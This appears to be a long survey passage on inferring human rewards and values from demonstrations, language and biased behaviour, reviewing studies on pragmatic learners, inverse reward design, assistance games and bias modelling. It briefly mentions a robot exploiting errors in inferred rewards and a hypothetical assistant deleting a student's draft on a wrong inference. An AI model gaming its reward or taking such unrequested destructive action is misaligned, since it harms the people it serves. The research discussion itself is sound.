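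People who were only doing the task took efficient routes. Those who were teaching visited a wider variety of safe colours and stayed on coloured tiles even when white ones, which everyone knew to be safe, were available. They returned to tiles they had already visited 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 times in the other group, often looping back and forth where two safe colours met. This looping makes sense as a way to show that both colours are safe, but it would puzzle an observer who assumed people were trying to be efficient. Even so, the two groups earned about the same number of points.

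Ho and colleagues then gave the paths to a standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm, which assumes the person is literal. It recovered the reward functions better from the teaching group's paths, so teaching can help even a learner that does not assume it. It is less clear whether a learner should assume teaching. Milli and Dragan (2019) reanalysed these data in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* and found that doing so brought no improvement.

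The participants had been told to teach and had a financial reason to do it well. The experiments are good evidence that people can choose informative demonstrations, but weaker evidence that they do so whenever a robot is present.

A newer experiment gave people a reason to help without asking them to teach. In *Pragmatic Reasoning in Design*, Ying, Van Uitert and colleagues (2026) asked 60 people to place keys on trays in a simulated room, so that another player could work out which key opened which door. A model of a designer who cares about both convenience and informativeness matched their placements much better (a correlation of 0.95) than a model of one who cares only about convenience (0.32). The researchers fitted both models to the same data, which favors the more flexible one, but the gap is too large for that alone to explain.

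A second group of 50 people guessed what each key opened. In one room, a key lay on a tray equally far from two doors, with other trays closer to the first door. Participants mostly concluded that it opened the second door, because a helpful designer would have put a key for the first door on one of the closer trays. People can apparently make informative choices and also interpret other people's choices pragmatically.

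Not everybody teaches by thinking about the learner. *Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?* (Harootonian, Ho and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier study by the same researchers in which a learner knew only some of the connections in a network of rewards. Human teachers saw the path the learner took and could reveal one connection. Their scores fell into two clusters. The better teachers seemed to infer what the learner didn't know, while others followed rules of thumb, such as pointing to the largest rewards. A single formula for how people teach would misdescribe one of these groups.

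### The grass example

Milli and Dragan give a simple example for working out what a pragmatic learner infers. A robot knows that people are allowed to walk on the pavement, and thinks walking on the grass is equally likely to be allowed or forbidden. It then sees a person take the pavement to their destination.

A literal person never walks on forbidden grass. If the grass is allowed, they have no preference, so they walk on it half the time. A literal learner that sees one walk on the pavement therefore gives the grass being forbidden a probability of

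1 / (1 + 1/2) = 2/3

Now suppose the person wants to inform this learner and follows Ho and colleagues' formula with α = 1. If the grass is allowed, walking on it would raise the learner's belief in the truth to 1, while using the pavement would lower that belief to 1/3. The person chooses in proportion to these numbers, so they walk on the grass 3/4 of the time and use the pavement 1/4 of the time. If the grass is forbidden, they always use the pavement.

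A pragmatic learner takes this into account. If the grass were allowed, the person would probably have walked on it to show that. One walk on the pavement now gives a probability of 1 / (1 + 1/4), or 4/5, that the grass is forbidden. The person can anticipate this inference, and the learner can anticipate that the person will do so.

| Level of reasoning | Chance of using the pavement if grass is allowed | Belief that grass is forbidden after one walk on the pavement |
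|---|---|---|
| Literal | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| One level deeper | 1/4 | 4/5 |
| Two levels deeper | 1/6 | 6/7 |
| Ten levels deeper | 1/22 | 22/23 |

The person's behaviour is the same in every row of the last column, so the conclusion becomes stronger only because the learner assumes the person thought more about what they could have done instead. A higher α has a similar effect. With α = 2, the belief reaches 10/11 after one level. In Milli and Dragan's version of the example, the person always walks on the grass if it is allowed, so a single walk on the pavement proves that walking on the grass is forbidden.

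### An equilibrium between teacher and learner

The recursion does not determine how many levels a learner should assume. Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, avoid choosing a number by looking for an equilibrium, in which the person's way of acting and the robot's way of interpreting it are consistent with each other. They keep the formula for noisy rationality but change what the person values:

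P(person's action a) ∝ exp(β × Q(s, b, a, robot's action; θ))

The new variable is b, the robot's current belief about the person's goal. The Q-value is now the reward that the two can expect together, including the benefit of making the robot's belief more accurate. The robot uses the same formula in Bayes' rule to interpret what the person does. Unlike Ho and colleagues' teacher, this person has no separate wish to inform the robot, and teaches only as far as it helps with the task.

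In their example, a person wants soup but the robot believes they want salad. Both dishes need tomatoes and bread, and only the salad needs spinach. On the second turn, the person waits. A literal robot fails to infer the right dish from this. A pragmatic robot, seeing the same actions, reasons that someone who wanted salad would have added spinach to make that clear, so it switches to soup.

With four recipes, Fisac and colleagues calculated how often each team would make the right dish.

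| Person's β | Literal person and literal robot | Pedagogic person and pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 29% |
| 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Perfectly rational | 71% | 100% |

Teaching helps little when the person acts almost at random, because the random actions obscure what the person is trying to teach. The benefit is large at higher values of β, where the person acts less randomly. But the simulated person behaved exactly as the robot assumed, so the benefit in real kitchens would probably be smaller than these figures.

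*Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments* (2022) reports a similar benefit for artificial teachers and learners. With 100 demonstrations per goal, a naive teacher and a literal learner scored 0.15 on a combined measure of recognising and reaching goals, while a pedagogic teacher and a pragmatic learner scored 0.62. Most of the improvement came from the learner, since a pragmatic learner with a naive teacher scored 0.52. "Pragmatic" had a looser meaning in this paper, where it involved training the learner to predict its own goals.

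Fisac and colleagues' method demands a lot of the person, who has to work out at least roughly what the robot currently believes, since the model treats errors in this estimate as noise. The person and the robot also have to share conventions. Suppose a person can press a blue or a red button to request a blue or a red object. Using the blue button to request a blue object is an equilibrium, but so is using it to request a red one, as long as the robot interprets it that way. People usually settle on the obvious convention, but Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that their mathematics does not explain which convention is obvious.

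### Speech as the same recursion

People also teach with words. The Rational Speech Act model, which Michael Frank and Noah Goodman introduced in 2012, applies the same reasoning to utterances. It builds on the philosopher Paul Grice's idea that speakers cooperate with their listeners. Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *How to talk so AI will learn*, set it out in three steps:

1. A literal listener rules out whatever is inconsistent with the dictionary meaning of the words.
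2. A speaker chooses an utterance with probability proportional to exp(β × ln P), where P is the probability that the literal listener would then give to the truth.
3. A pragmatic listener applies Bayes' rule to this speaker.

Since exp(β × ln P) equals P^β, the speaker follows the same rule as Ho and colleagues' teacher, with β in place of α.

Suppose Alice says she ate some of the cookies, and Bob initially thinks it equally likely that she ate all of them or only part. "Some" is literally true in both cases, so a literal listener stays at 1/2. If Alice had eaten them all, saying "all" would have raised the literal listener's belief in the truth to 1, while "some" would have left it at 1/2. With β = 1, she would then have said "some" only 1/3 of the time. A pragmatic Bob therefore assigns a probability of 1 / (1 + 1/3), or 3/4, to her having eaten only part. Another level of reasoning gives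 5/6. Like the walk on the pavement, "some" fits both possibilities but suggests one of them, because the speaker passed over a clearer signal for the other.

#### Instructions and descriptions

To infer values, the listener has to infer a reward function. Sumers and colleagues give the example of a guide advising tourists on picking mushrooms. A mushroom's value depends on features such as its colour and whether it has spots. The guide can give an instruction, such as to pick the spotted red one, or a description, such as that blue mushrooms are worth −2.

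Which is better depends on how long the tourist will be without help. Sumers and colleagues call the number of choices the tourist will make the horizon, H, and assume that the guide tries to maximise

(1/H) × reward in the present patch + (1 − 1/H) × expected reward in an unknown future patch

With H = 1, only the present patch matters, and an instruction is best. With H = 4, future patches have three quarters of the weight, and a description is more useful because it applies to mushrooms that the guide has not seen. To a pragmatic listener, an instruction therefore suggests that the guide was thinking only about the present patch, so the listener should be careful about generalising from it.

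In an experiment, 99 people advised 28 tourists each, producing 2,772 utterances. They mostly gave instructions when the tourist was visiting a single patch and descriptions when there were more to come. The researchers measured the reward different learners would earn in future patches after hearing each utterance. A literal learner averaged 0.79. A pragmatic learner that knew the horizon averaged 0.93, and one that inferred it from the utterance averaged 0.94. Two learners that each assumed a fixed horizon averaged 0.83 and 0.91.

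Inferring the horizon worked slightly better than knowing it, probably because people did not follow the theory exactly and the learner with the less definite assumption coped better. People also departed from the model by being honest. A speaker who cares only about the listener's reward should exaggerate, for example by saying that spots are worth 2 when they are worth 1, but participants regularly chose the true statement even when exaggerating would have worked better. A learner that assumed honesty could have drawn stronger conclusions.

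Participants chose what to say from menus, which removed the difficulty of interpreting free-form language. *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (2020) used natural language from live interactions with people, and its pragmatic learner performed almost as well as a human learner.

Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022), in *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*, also worked with free text. Suppose a customer asks for "the JetBlue flight", which happens to be expensive. A learner that considers only the chosen flight might infer that the customer likes both JetBlue and high prices. The wording suggests that the airline mattered, and leaves open whether the customer would have liked to pay less. Lin and colleagues combine the two sources of evidence:

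P(utterance | reward) = α × P(utterance as a way to get the right flight) + (1 − α) × P(utterance as a description of the reward)

This α differs from the one in Ho and colleagues' formula. It represents how much the speaker cares about the current booking relative to later ones. At α = 1, the learner treats language only as a way of pointing to a flight.

Lin and colleagues collected 2,568 utterances from pairs of people playing a flight-booking game. One player knew the preferences and the other booked the flights. The pair scored more if the second player could choose correctly without asking again, so the first had a reason to say things that would be useful later. The full model was 12% more accurate, in relative terms, than models that treated language only as a description of actions. The test set was the 91 highest-scoring games, in which the players had communicated best. This probably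 favours a model of cooperative speech, and the benefit might be smaller with people who explain themselves badly.

### Written rewards as evidence

A designer who writes a reward function is also communicating with a machine. Taking the function literally causes trouble when the machine meets a situation the designer did not consider. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes treating the function as a statement about the cases the designer had in mind.

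*Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) describes the assumption behind this: designers are likely to choose a reward function that leads to good behaviour in the training environment, as judged by what they truly want. With noisy rationality, it becomes

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × true value of the behaviour that the written reward produces in training)

*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) gives the example of a self-driving car whose designer was thinking only of clear weather. Suppose the written reward makes the car stay two seconds behind the car in front. The designer may want two seconds in all conditions, or two seconds in clear weather and four in rain. The written reward produces the right behaviour in clear weather in both cases, so the formula gives that reward the same probability in each. The learner's beliefs about rain therefore don't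 change.

A car that took the reward literally would keep a two-second gap in heavy rain. With inverse reward design, the car would still be uncertain about what the designer wants in rain, and could choose a longer gap to be safe. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this kind of cautious planning in new environments and report that it can reduce both side effects and reward hacking.

The designer in this model is a teacher who writes for a machine that will follow the reward function to the letter. The learner then reasons about why the designer wrote it that way, which places the learner one level above the literal machine, as in the grass example. The method depends on the designer having got the training cases roughly right and on the learner knowing what those cases were. Otherwise, the learner will treat the wrong parts of the reward function as reliable.

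*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* extends the idea to several environments. The designer writes a separate reward function for each, without having to make them agree, and the learner combines them as independent evidence about a single true reward function.

Sumers and colleagues point out that language has some advantages over written rewards. Non-experts can use it, and they can talk about things that are not present, such as a poisonous mushroom the learner has never seen.

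### Making pragmatic learning practical

Three papers from 2026 try to make it easier to use these ideas, and each asks something different of the person.

Lazarski and Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, identify a class of assistance games in which a single action can completely reveal the person's goal. In their example, a person and a robot start with two stacked blocks and build either a wide shape, which needs two more blocks at the side, or a tall shape, which needs one at the side and one on top. The person places a block, and then the robot places the last one.

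If the person wants the wide shape, they have to place their block at the side. But a literal person who wanted the tall shape would do the same half the time. If the robot's initial probability for the wide shape is b, a literal robot can raise it to at most

2b / (1 + b)

With b = 1/2 this is 2/3, the same as in the grass example. With b = 20% it is 33%, so the tall shape is still more likely and the robot puts its block on top. The robot would also have completed the tall shape if the person had started with a block on top. Whenever b is below 1/3, the person cannot stop the robot from building the wrong shape.

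Lazarski and Fisac's solution needs only one round of reasoning about a literal robot that occasionally errs. Someone who wants the tall shape can start in either place, but a block on top makes that goal obvious, while the robot is more likely to misunderstand a block at the side. They should therefore always start on top, so a block at the side can only mean the wide shape. A pragmatic robot that sees one becomes certain of this, whatever it believed before. Lazarski and Fisac prove that this happens in any game where the best signals for different goals never overlap. If signalling also doesn't reduce the reward, one round of reasoning is enough to reach the best possible play, which a simple algorithm can find.

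The proof assumes a perfectly rational person who exploits even a tiny advantage. For less rational people, the signal is weaker. If b is 20% and the imagined literal robot has β = 1, the pragmatic robot's belief in the wide shape, according to the formulas, is 42% when the person's β is 2, 71% when it is 5 and 95% when it is 10. The proof also restricts how much the person can give up to send a signal, which excludes many games. In the office supplies example, a person with θ = 0.49 has to give up 0.02 to send the right signal. Lazarski and Fisac tested the method only in simulated block-building, so it is unknown whether people would discover the convention themselves.

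Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study assistance games in general, played over many rounds, in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*. The person's preference can change between rounds, but not in response to the play. With ten preferences and ten actions for each player, there are 10²⁰ possible pairs of policies, too many to check one by one. Their algorithms run in a reasonable time and guarantee at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the reward of the best fixed pair of policies, minus a per-round shortfall that shrinks towards zero.

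They also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction in every game unless RP = NP, which most computer scientists believe is false. So designers cannot expect a fast method that plays every assistance game almost perfectly. This is consistent with Lazarski and Fisac's result, because their method reaches the full 100% only for games with clear and free signals.

The guarantee requires the person to follow an algorithm too. In each round, they calculate a good pair of policies, one for each player, and carry out their own. They change plans rarely, which gives the assistant time to adapt. The assistant can use a fairly general learning method, so the person does most of the coordinating. This seems reasonable for two machines that have to cooperate, but it is a much less plausible description of a human user than noisy rationality.

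*ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (Mirenzi and Admoni, forthcoming in 2027) makes the person's job easier by having the learner report what it believes. In most methods that use comparisons, the learner chooses the questions. Because it does not know the answers in advance, a question yields at most one bit on average, equivalent to ruling out half of the remaining possibilities. A teacher who knows the answer can choose a comparison that rules out three quarters. In simulations, a teacher who also knew exactly what the learner believed needed about half as many rounds as a learner that chose its own questions.

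Real teachers lose track of what a learner knows. Mirenzi and Admoni describe a family teaching a robot to set the table. One person explains the cutlery on Monday, and another corrects the position of the mugs on Thursday. The first person then returns and wastes time teaching the mug position, which the robot has already learned. When four simulated teachers took turns, they lost part of their advantage over a learner that asked its own questions.

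To prevent this, the learner makes a statement by showing the teacher a comparison it can already answer. The statement can summarise the learner's beliefs or correct what the learner estimates the teacher has got wrong about them. Mirenzi and Admoni tested both kinds with 101 people, who took turns with a simulated second teacher. Corrections left the learner closer to the true reward function than summaries did, and they also did better in both tests against making no statement. But when the researchers measured only the improvement from the participants' own teaching, corrections were no better than summaries. The method assumes that people absorb each statement and update their picture of the learner much as the learner would. The second result may mean that they do so only in part.

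## The case for modelling people's systematic errors

Suppose someone smokes every day and wishes they could stop. A learner that treats mistakes as random slips will conclude that the person prefers smoking, and will become more certain with every further day of smoking. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) use this case in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* to argue that a learner should model the systematic error. With the right model of temptation, it could predict the smoking and still infer that the person wants to quit.

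### Temptation and false beliefs

Evans and colleagues model two kinds of error. The first is false beliefs, such as thinking a closed restaurant is open. The second is hyperbolic discounting, where a reward d days away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its value. With k = 1, $100 now is better than $110 tomorrow (discounted values of 100 and 55), but $110 in 31 days is better than $100 in 30 (3.44 and 3.23). Someone who plans to wait for the larger sum will therefore change their mind on day 30. An ordinary discount factor γ never causes this reversal, because each extra day shrinks a reward by the same proportion.

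Naive people don't foresee these reversals, while sophisticated people do and plan around them. In the main example, a person walking to lunch can choose a vegetarian café or either of two branches of a doughnut shop. They take the shortest path towards the café, which passes the farther branch, and stop there for doughnuts. This route is inefficient whatever the person prefers, because anyone who wanted doughnuts from the start would have gone to the nearer branch. A learner can explain the route as heavy noise or as a naive person giving in to temptation.

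If the person is naive, the learner can use their route to narrow down their values. Suppose doughnuts are worth 6, k is 1 per step, the nearer branch is 4 steps away, the farther one is 5 and the café is 7. The person sets off for the café only if its discounted value, V/8, exceeds the nearer branch's 6/5, so they must value the café at more than 9.6. They give in when the farther branch is 1 step away and the café is 3 only if V/4 is below 6/2, so they must value the café at less than 12. The learner can infer that the person values the café more than the doughnuts they ate, but less than twice as much.

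A sophisticated person with similar values takes a longer route to the café to avoid the temptation. Someone who wanted noodles would walk the same way if the route also passed a noodle shop they didn't know was closed, and would then settle for the café. To weigh such explanations, the learner applies Bayes' rule to combinations of values, beliefs, k, noise level and type of planner (consistent, naive or sophisticated). It has to know which errors are possible, but it doesn't need to know in advance which ones this person makes.

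In another test, the learner observed a person walk to get doughnuts twice and take a detour to the café once. It assigned a 59% probability to the person preferring the café. A version that did not model time-inconsistency inferred that the person preferred doughnuts and had to treat the detour as noise.

Evans and colleagues compared these inferences with people's. They asked 120 people, who had already seen the person go to the café twice and knew that the person had accurate beliefs, to rate explanations of the walks. The highest-rated explanations were that the person was giving in to temptation or avoiding it. Without this information, 71 other people more often wrote explanations based on false beliefs or plain preferences, and the model agreed with them about the three most plausible explanations. After seeing the three walks, 54% of 50 people thought the person preferred the café,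 which is close to an even split. These experiments test whether the learner interprets behaviour as people do, but people may also be wrong about what someone values.

### Biases as changes to one equation

Psychologists have described far more biases than these two. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, put a range of them into a common form by starting from the Bellman update, the standard calculation of long-run value:

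V(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) × (r + γV(s′))

The value of state s is the expected reward r of the best action, plus the discounted value of the next state s′. A perfect planner repeats this calculation for every state until the values stop changing. Each bias changes one part of this calculation.

| Part of the calculation | Bias | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of the best action | Noisy rationality | Better actions are likelier but not certain |
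| Believed transitions | Illusion of control | Outcomes seem more predictable than they are |
| Believed transitions | Optimism or pessimism | Good outcomes seem likelier or less likely than they are |
| Felt rewards | Prospect theory | Large rewards feel smaller, and losses can loom larger than gains |
| Sum of rewards | Attention to extremes | The most intense moment counts for more than the total |
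| Discounting | Short-sightedness or hyperbolic discounting | Later rewards shrink too fast or drop out altogether |

For optimism, the person replaces the true probability of each outcome with

believed P(s′) ∝ P(s′ | s, a) × exp(ω × (r + γV(s′)))

At ω = 0 the person's beliefs are accurate. If an action is equally likely to lead to an outcome worth 1 or one worth 0, a person with ω = 1 believes the better outcome has a 73% chance, and a person with ω = 3.16 believes it has a 96% chance. Negative values of ω describe pessimists.

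The prospect-theory bias takes its name from Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people judge gains and losses. It changes what a reward feels like:

felt reward = ln(1 + r) for a gain, and −c × ln(1 + |r|) for a loss

With c = 2, a gain of 10 feels like 2.4 and a loss of 10 feels like −4.8.

#### When biased people reveal more

Chan and colleagues tested these biases in 20 random environments, each with 10 states and two actions. Three of the states gave a reward when the person left them, and each reward had four possible values, so there were 4³ = 64 candidate reward functions. Simulated people produced records of 3, 15 or 30 steps. The learner was given the person's bias and applied Bayes' rule exactly, so none of its errors came from approximation. Its score was the log loss, −ln of the probability it gave to the true reward function, so lower scores were better. Giving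 all 64 candidates equal probability would score ln 64, or about 4.16.

With 30 steps, every bias except the prospect-theory one had at least one setting that led to better inference than perfect rationality did, although Chan and colleagues had expected perfectly rational people to be the easiest to learn from. The best setting was optimism with ω = 3.16. The second best was a setting of the "illusion of control" that describes the opposite error, in which a person thinks outcomes are less predictable than they are. Noisy rationality with β = 10 was third. Many other settings made inference worse, especially extreme ones. Results were similar on an icy 5-by-5 grid with holes.

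A learner can infer a person's reward function from their behaviour only if different reward functions would lead them to behave differently. In the icy grid, one reward is worth 4, and a closer one is worth either 1 or 0. A perfectly rational person walks around a hole to the larger reward in both cases, so the learner can't infer what the closer one is worth. A person who plans only five steps ahead takes the closer reward only if it is worth 1, so their choice reveals its value.

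Mutual information measures this. It is the learner's uncertainty about the reward function θ before seeing the person's policy, minus the uncertainty that remains afterwards:

I(θ; policy) = H(θ) − H(θ | policy)

With 64 equally likely reward functions, the entropy H(θ) is 6 bits. The mutual information between the reward function and the person's policy is 0 if they would follow the same policy under all 64, and 6 bits if each reward function leads to a different policy. A perfectly rational person aims to maximise reward, not to have a distinct policy for each reward function.

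Chan and colleagues prove that the difference can be arbitrarily large, even for noisy rationality. Suppose a person repeatedly chooses between an option worth 0 and one worth 1, 2 or 3. A perfectly rational person always takes the second option, so their choices don't reveal its value. With β = 1, a noisily rational person takes it 73%, 88% or 95% of the time, depending on its value, so a learner that knew the person's exact rate could work out the value. In practice, a learner can only estimate the rate from a limited number of choices, and it also needs to know β.

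Like mistakes, uncertainty can produce such variation. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) studies people who make yes-or-no decisions without knowing all the facts, and whose preferences are about which kind of mistake is worse. It proves that these preferences are easier to identify when the decisions are more uncertain. For instance, two doctors who disagree about whether a false alarm is worse than a missed illness will still treat clear-cut cases the same way, so their disagreement shows only in doubtful cases.

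Chan and colleagues found the same effect in a driving simulator. A car had to merge between two others, and the learner considered four possible weights the driver might put on keeping to a target speed. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whatever the weight. The learner's log loss was 1.383, almost the same as the 1.386 it would get by giving the four weights equal probability. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead went off the road to overtake when the weight on speed was high, and the log loss fell to 0.690, which is about as good as narrowing the four weights down to two.

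Chan and colleagues point out that this suggests training people to be short-sighted when they demonstrate a task. These people would in effect be teaching, and it is unknown whether people could do this reliably.

#### When the learner has the wrong bias

These benefits require the correct model. Chan and colleagues also gave the learner records of biased people's behaviour and had it assume noisy rationality with β = 10. The learner could then do worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its prior. A log loss above 4.16 means that, on average, the evidence made it less confident in the truth. In the icy grid, for example, a short-sighted person walks to the closer reward because they never consider the farther one. The learner takes this as evidence that the farther reward is not worth much more.

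The comparison is somewhat unfair to noisy rationality because the learner used a fixed and fairly high β. Ghosal and colleagues' results suggest that fitting β to the person might have kept the learner from doing worse than its prior.

A learner can benefit from a model of the bias that is only roughly right. In many cases, a learner that modelled the right type of bias but got its size wrong still did much better than one that assumed noisy rationality. Some simulated people planned only a few steps ahead, and others discounted the future steeply. A learner that modelled one of these biases as the other also did better than one that assumed noisy rationality.

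This study used only simulated people because checking the learner's answer about a real person would require first inferring that person's reward function, using a human model that might itself be wrong. This problem affects the whole field.

### Learning the planner from data

Choosing by hand which bias to model is risky. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) describes a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and still misses the deadline, because people underestimate how long tasks take. A learner that models only hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys writing late into the night, and delete the draft so that the student can write it again.

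Shah and colleagues therefore tried to learn the planner from data. This cannot work without assumptions, because some planner can make any reward function fit any behaviour. They assume that a person plans in the same way in similar environments, and then add one of two further assumptions:

- The experimenter knows the person's reward function for some of the tasks.
- The person is close to optimal.

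The planner is a neural network whose structure suits the Bellman update. It takes a map and a reward function and produces a policy. Under the first assumption, the researchers trained the network on 7,000 policies with known rewards. They then froze it and adjusted the rewards for 1,000 further policies until the network's output matched the behaviour. Under the second assumption, they trained the network to imitate a simulated optimal planner, then adjusted the network and the rewards together to fit 8,000 policies from the biased person.

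The test simulated twelve kinds of people on 14-by-14 grids, with seven squares that carried a reward or a penalty. Six made no random errors: an optimal planner, naive and sophisticated hyperbolic discounters, a short-sighted planner, and one overconfident and one underconfident about where their moves would take them. The other six were noisy versions of these. The table gives the reward earned by acting on the inferred reward function, as a percentage of the maximum. All four columns use the same kind of network.

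| Simulated person | Assumes optimality | Assumes noisy rationality | Learns from known rewards | Learns from near-optimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 87.3 | 73.9 | 86.9 | 88.5 |
| Naive | 86.4 | 74.4 | 91.1 | 87.5 |
| Noisy, otherwise unbiased | 8.5 | 90.7 | 91.4 | 91.3 |
| Noisy and naive | 52.8 | 77.3 | 98.5 | 75.8 |
| Noisy and overconfident | 7.0 | 84.1 | 79.2 | 86.3 |
| Average of all twelve | 67.0 | 79.7 | 89.5 | 86.4 |

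On average, learning the planner worked better than assuming one. But the network was a poor substitute for exact planning. When Shah and colleagues replaced it with an exact calculation that assumed optimality, the score for optimal people rose to 98.1%. The exact calculation also beat both learned planners for all five biased people who made no random errors, scoring between 87.5% and 98.9%, even though it wrongly assumed they were optimal. Shah and colleagues suggest that in this task it is often enough to find the best square, and that even biased people usually end up there. The exact calculation was much less reliable for people who made random errors, and its score fell below 9% for two of them.

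The second assumption was essential when no rewards were known. Without the initial training on an optimal planner, acting on the inferred rewards earned 2.6% of the maximum. Yet this version predicted people's actions in new grids better than any of the others. Its accuracy for the optimal person was 72%, compared with 64% for the version with the initial training. A learner can therefore predict behaviour well while being almost completely wrong about values.

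#### False beliefs about how things move

A learner has less to find out if it assumes that only one part of the planner is wrong. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, consider people whose actions would be sensible if the world worked the way they think it does. For example, people tend to underestimate inertia, so a driver may skid on ice while doing what would have worked on a dry road.

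In the first stage of the method, people perform tasks with known rewards, and the learner looks for the beliefs about movement that make their actions noisily rational. It then uses these beliefs to interpret the same people's actions when their goals are unknown.

If every task in the first stage has the same goal, the learner can explain any action by supposing that the person believes every action leads straight to that goal. Using tasks with different goals rules this out, because the same beliefs then have to explain the person's behaviour in all of them. Another remedy is to assume that people expect only results that some real action could produce, as if they had mixed up the controls.

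In simulated grids, standard inverse reinforcement learning inferred the wrong rewards from simulated people with false beliefs, but could infer accurate rewards when it used the learned beliefs. Reddy and colleagues also had twelve people play Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft between two flags. The learned beliefs about the game's physics explained the players' actions better than the real physics did. The system could then estimate where a player was trying to go and choose the control that would take them there. This is evidence that real people have false beliefs that a learner can use, but the study with real people tested assistance rather than inferring rewards. The method also assumes that beliefs stay fixed, which is doubtful for someone still getting used to the controls.

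People can also be wrong about a robot's abilities. Gong and Zhang (2020) point out in *What Is It You Really Want of Me?* that these mistaken beliefs affect how people rate the robot's behaviour, so a learner that takes the ratings at face value can misjudge what people want.

#### Going straight from behaviour to rewards

If examples with known rewards are available, the learner may not need a planner. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) train a neural network to take behaviour as input and predict the reward of any given state. The behaviour can be a poor attempt at the task, as long as it indicates what the person wants.

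They prove that, under technical conditions, this method approaches the best possible inference from the available behaviour as the training data grow. The main condition is that people behave the same way in training and in use. On Shah and colleagues' grids, the method scored close to the maximum for all twelve kinds of simulated people, and it matched or beat the planner learned from known rewards every time.

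Schwarzer and colleagues also tested it on a simulated robot arm, with 1,280 training tasks, 100 demonstrations per task and 10,000 states labelled with rewards. In one test, the arm only reached towards the place where an object should go, without picking it up. A robot trained on the inferred rewards scored 0.82, where 1 means the object reached the goal and 0 means it got no closer. Training on the true rewards gave 0.90, and methods that imitated the gestures scored 0 or less. The method also did better with an arm whose reach was always wrong in the same way than with a very noisy one, because the network can learn to reverse a consistent error.

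This takes a lot of labelled data. In another test on the same task, the arm circled a wrong position. The score was 0.78 with the full training set, but 0.02 with 80 tasks and 100 labelled states per task. The inferred rewards could also be badly wrong in states that the labels didn't cover, and the robot sometimes exploited these errors.

The known rewards are also the weak point when the method is applied to real people. An experimenter can assign someone a goal in a game and record what they do, but people may make different mistakes when pursuing an assigned goal than when pursuing their own. If they do, the guarantee no longer applies.

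### Errors that stay the same

A model of the human can allow for systematic errors without listing them. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, start from the fact that people are consistent. Suppose someone walks to work by route A four days in a row, although route B is shorter. A learner that already knows the person's goal and assumes noisy rationality treats each day's choice as independent, so it still predicts route B on the fifth day.

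Laidlaw and Dragan apply the exponential formula to whole policies instead:

P(policy) ∝ exp(β × expected total reward of the policy)

The person draws one policy and keeps to it, so past actions help to predict future ones. In a simplified example, the only possible policies are always taking route A and always taking route B, and the formula gives them probabilities of 27% and 73%. After seeing the person take A once, the learner gives A a probability of 100% on every later day. With noisy rationality, the probability of A would stay at 27% every day. The full method also includes policies that mix routes, so the learner's predictions change more gradually.

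They tested their model on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. The model predicted people's actions far better than noisy rationality did, and about as well as an imitation model trained on much more human data. It adapted to each player within a game of less than three minutes.

In these tests, the learner knew the reward function. Laidlaw and Dragan hope the model will also get better results when inferring unknown rewards, but people's consistency makes this harder in one respect. If the learner doesn't know what the commuter wants, four walks along route A could reflect either habit or a liking for the scenery.

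### Attention, practice and foresight

More recent work looks at where errors come from. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, model drivers who can't attend to everything. The driver selects a few objects, weighing how useful each is for planning against the effort of keeping it in mind, and then plans as if nothing else existed. Habits also affect the selection, so someone who learned to drive in southern California may tend to ignore ice.

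The first test used a simple grid with parked cars, traffic cones and patches of ice. The learner observed 125 trips by each of 1,000 simulated drivers and recovered their tendencies to notice or ignore ice and cones fairly well. It did less well with parked cars, because the penalty for hitting one is so high that drivers attended to the cars whatever their habits. In a more realistic simulator, with ten scenes from the Waymo Open Dataset, 80 short trips (about 12 minutes of driving) were enough to estimate three other attentional habits.

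Banerjee and colleagues also tested whether standard inverse reinforcement learning could explain a driver who ignores ice as one who likes driving on it. They let the algorithm add a reward for driving on ice and adjust both the noise and the discount factor. The best-fitting model was noisier than the driver, sometimes failed to reach the goal, and visited mainly one of two patches that the driver had visited about equally often. In this case the wrong explanation fitted visibly worse, which is encouraging for efforts to tell biases from values. However, the learner knew the driver's other rewards, and all the drivers were simulated.

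People may also make mistakes because they haven't yet found out what they like. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) give the example of someone who tries several film genres before discovering that they enjoy thrillers most. They prove what an observer can infer under two assumptions about how such people improve.

The weaker assumption is that the person has no regret, meaning their average loss compared with always making the best choice shrinks to zero. An observer can then do nearly as well as the person by guessing that the latest choice is the best one. But in general the observer cannot learn the values of the other options. For example, someone who watches only thrillers might dislike everything else or like all genres equally.

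The stronger assumption is that the person is noisily rational and that their estimates of the rewards become accurate over time. The observer can then infer differences in value from how often the person chooses each option. If β is 1 and someone watches thrillers 73% of the time and comedies 27%, thrillers are worth ln(0.73/0.27), or about 1, more to them than comedies. Choices made during early exploration distort these frequencies, but their effect fades. If the person's total error grows no faster than the square root of the number of choices, the observer's average error also shrinks towards zero. As in Chan and colleagues' example, the observer learns about the inferior options only because the person still chooses them occasionally.

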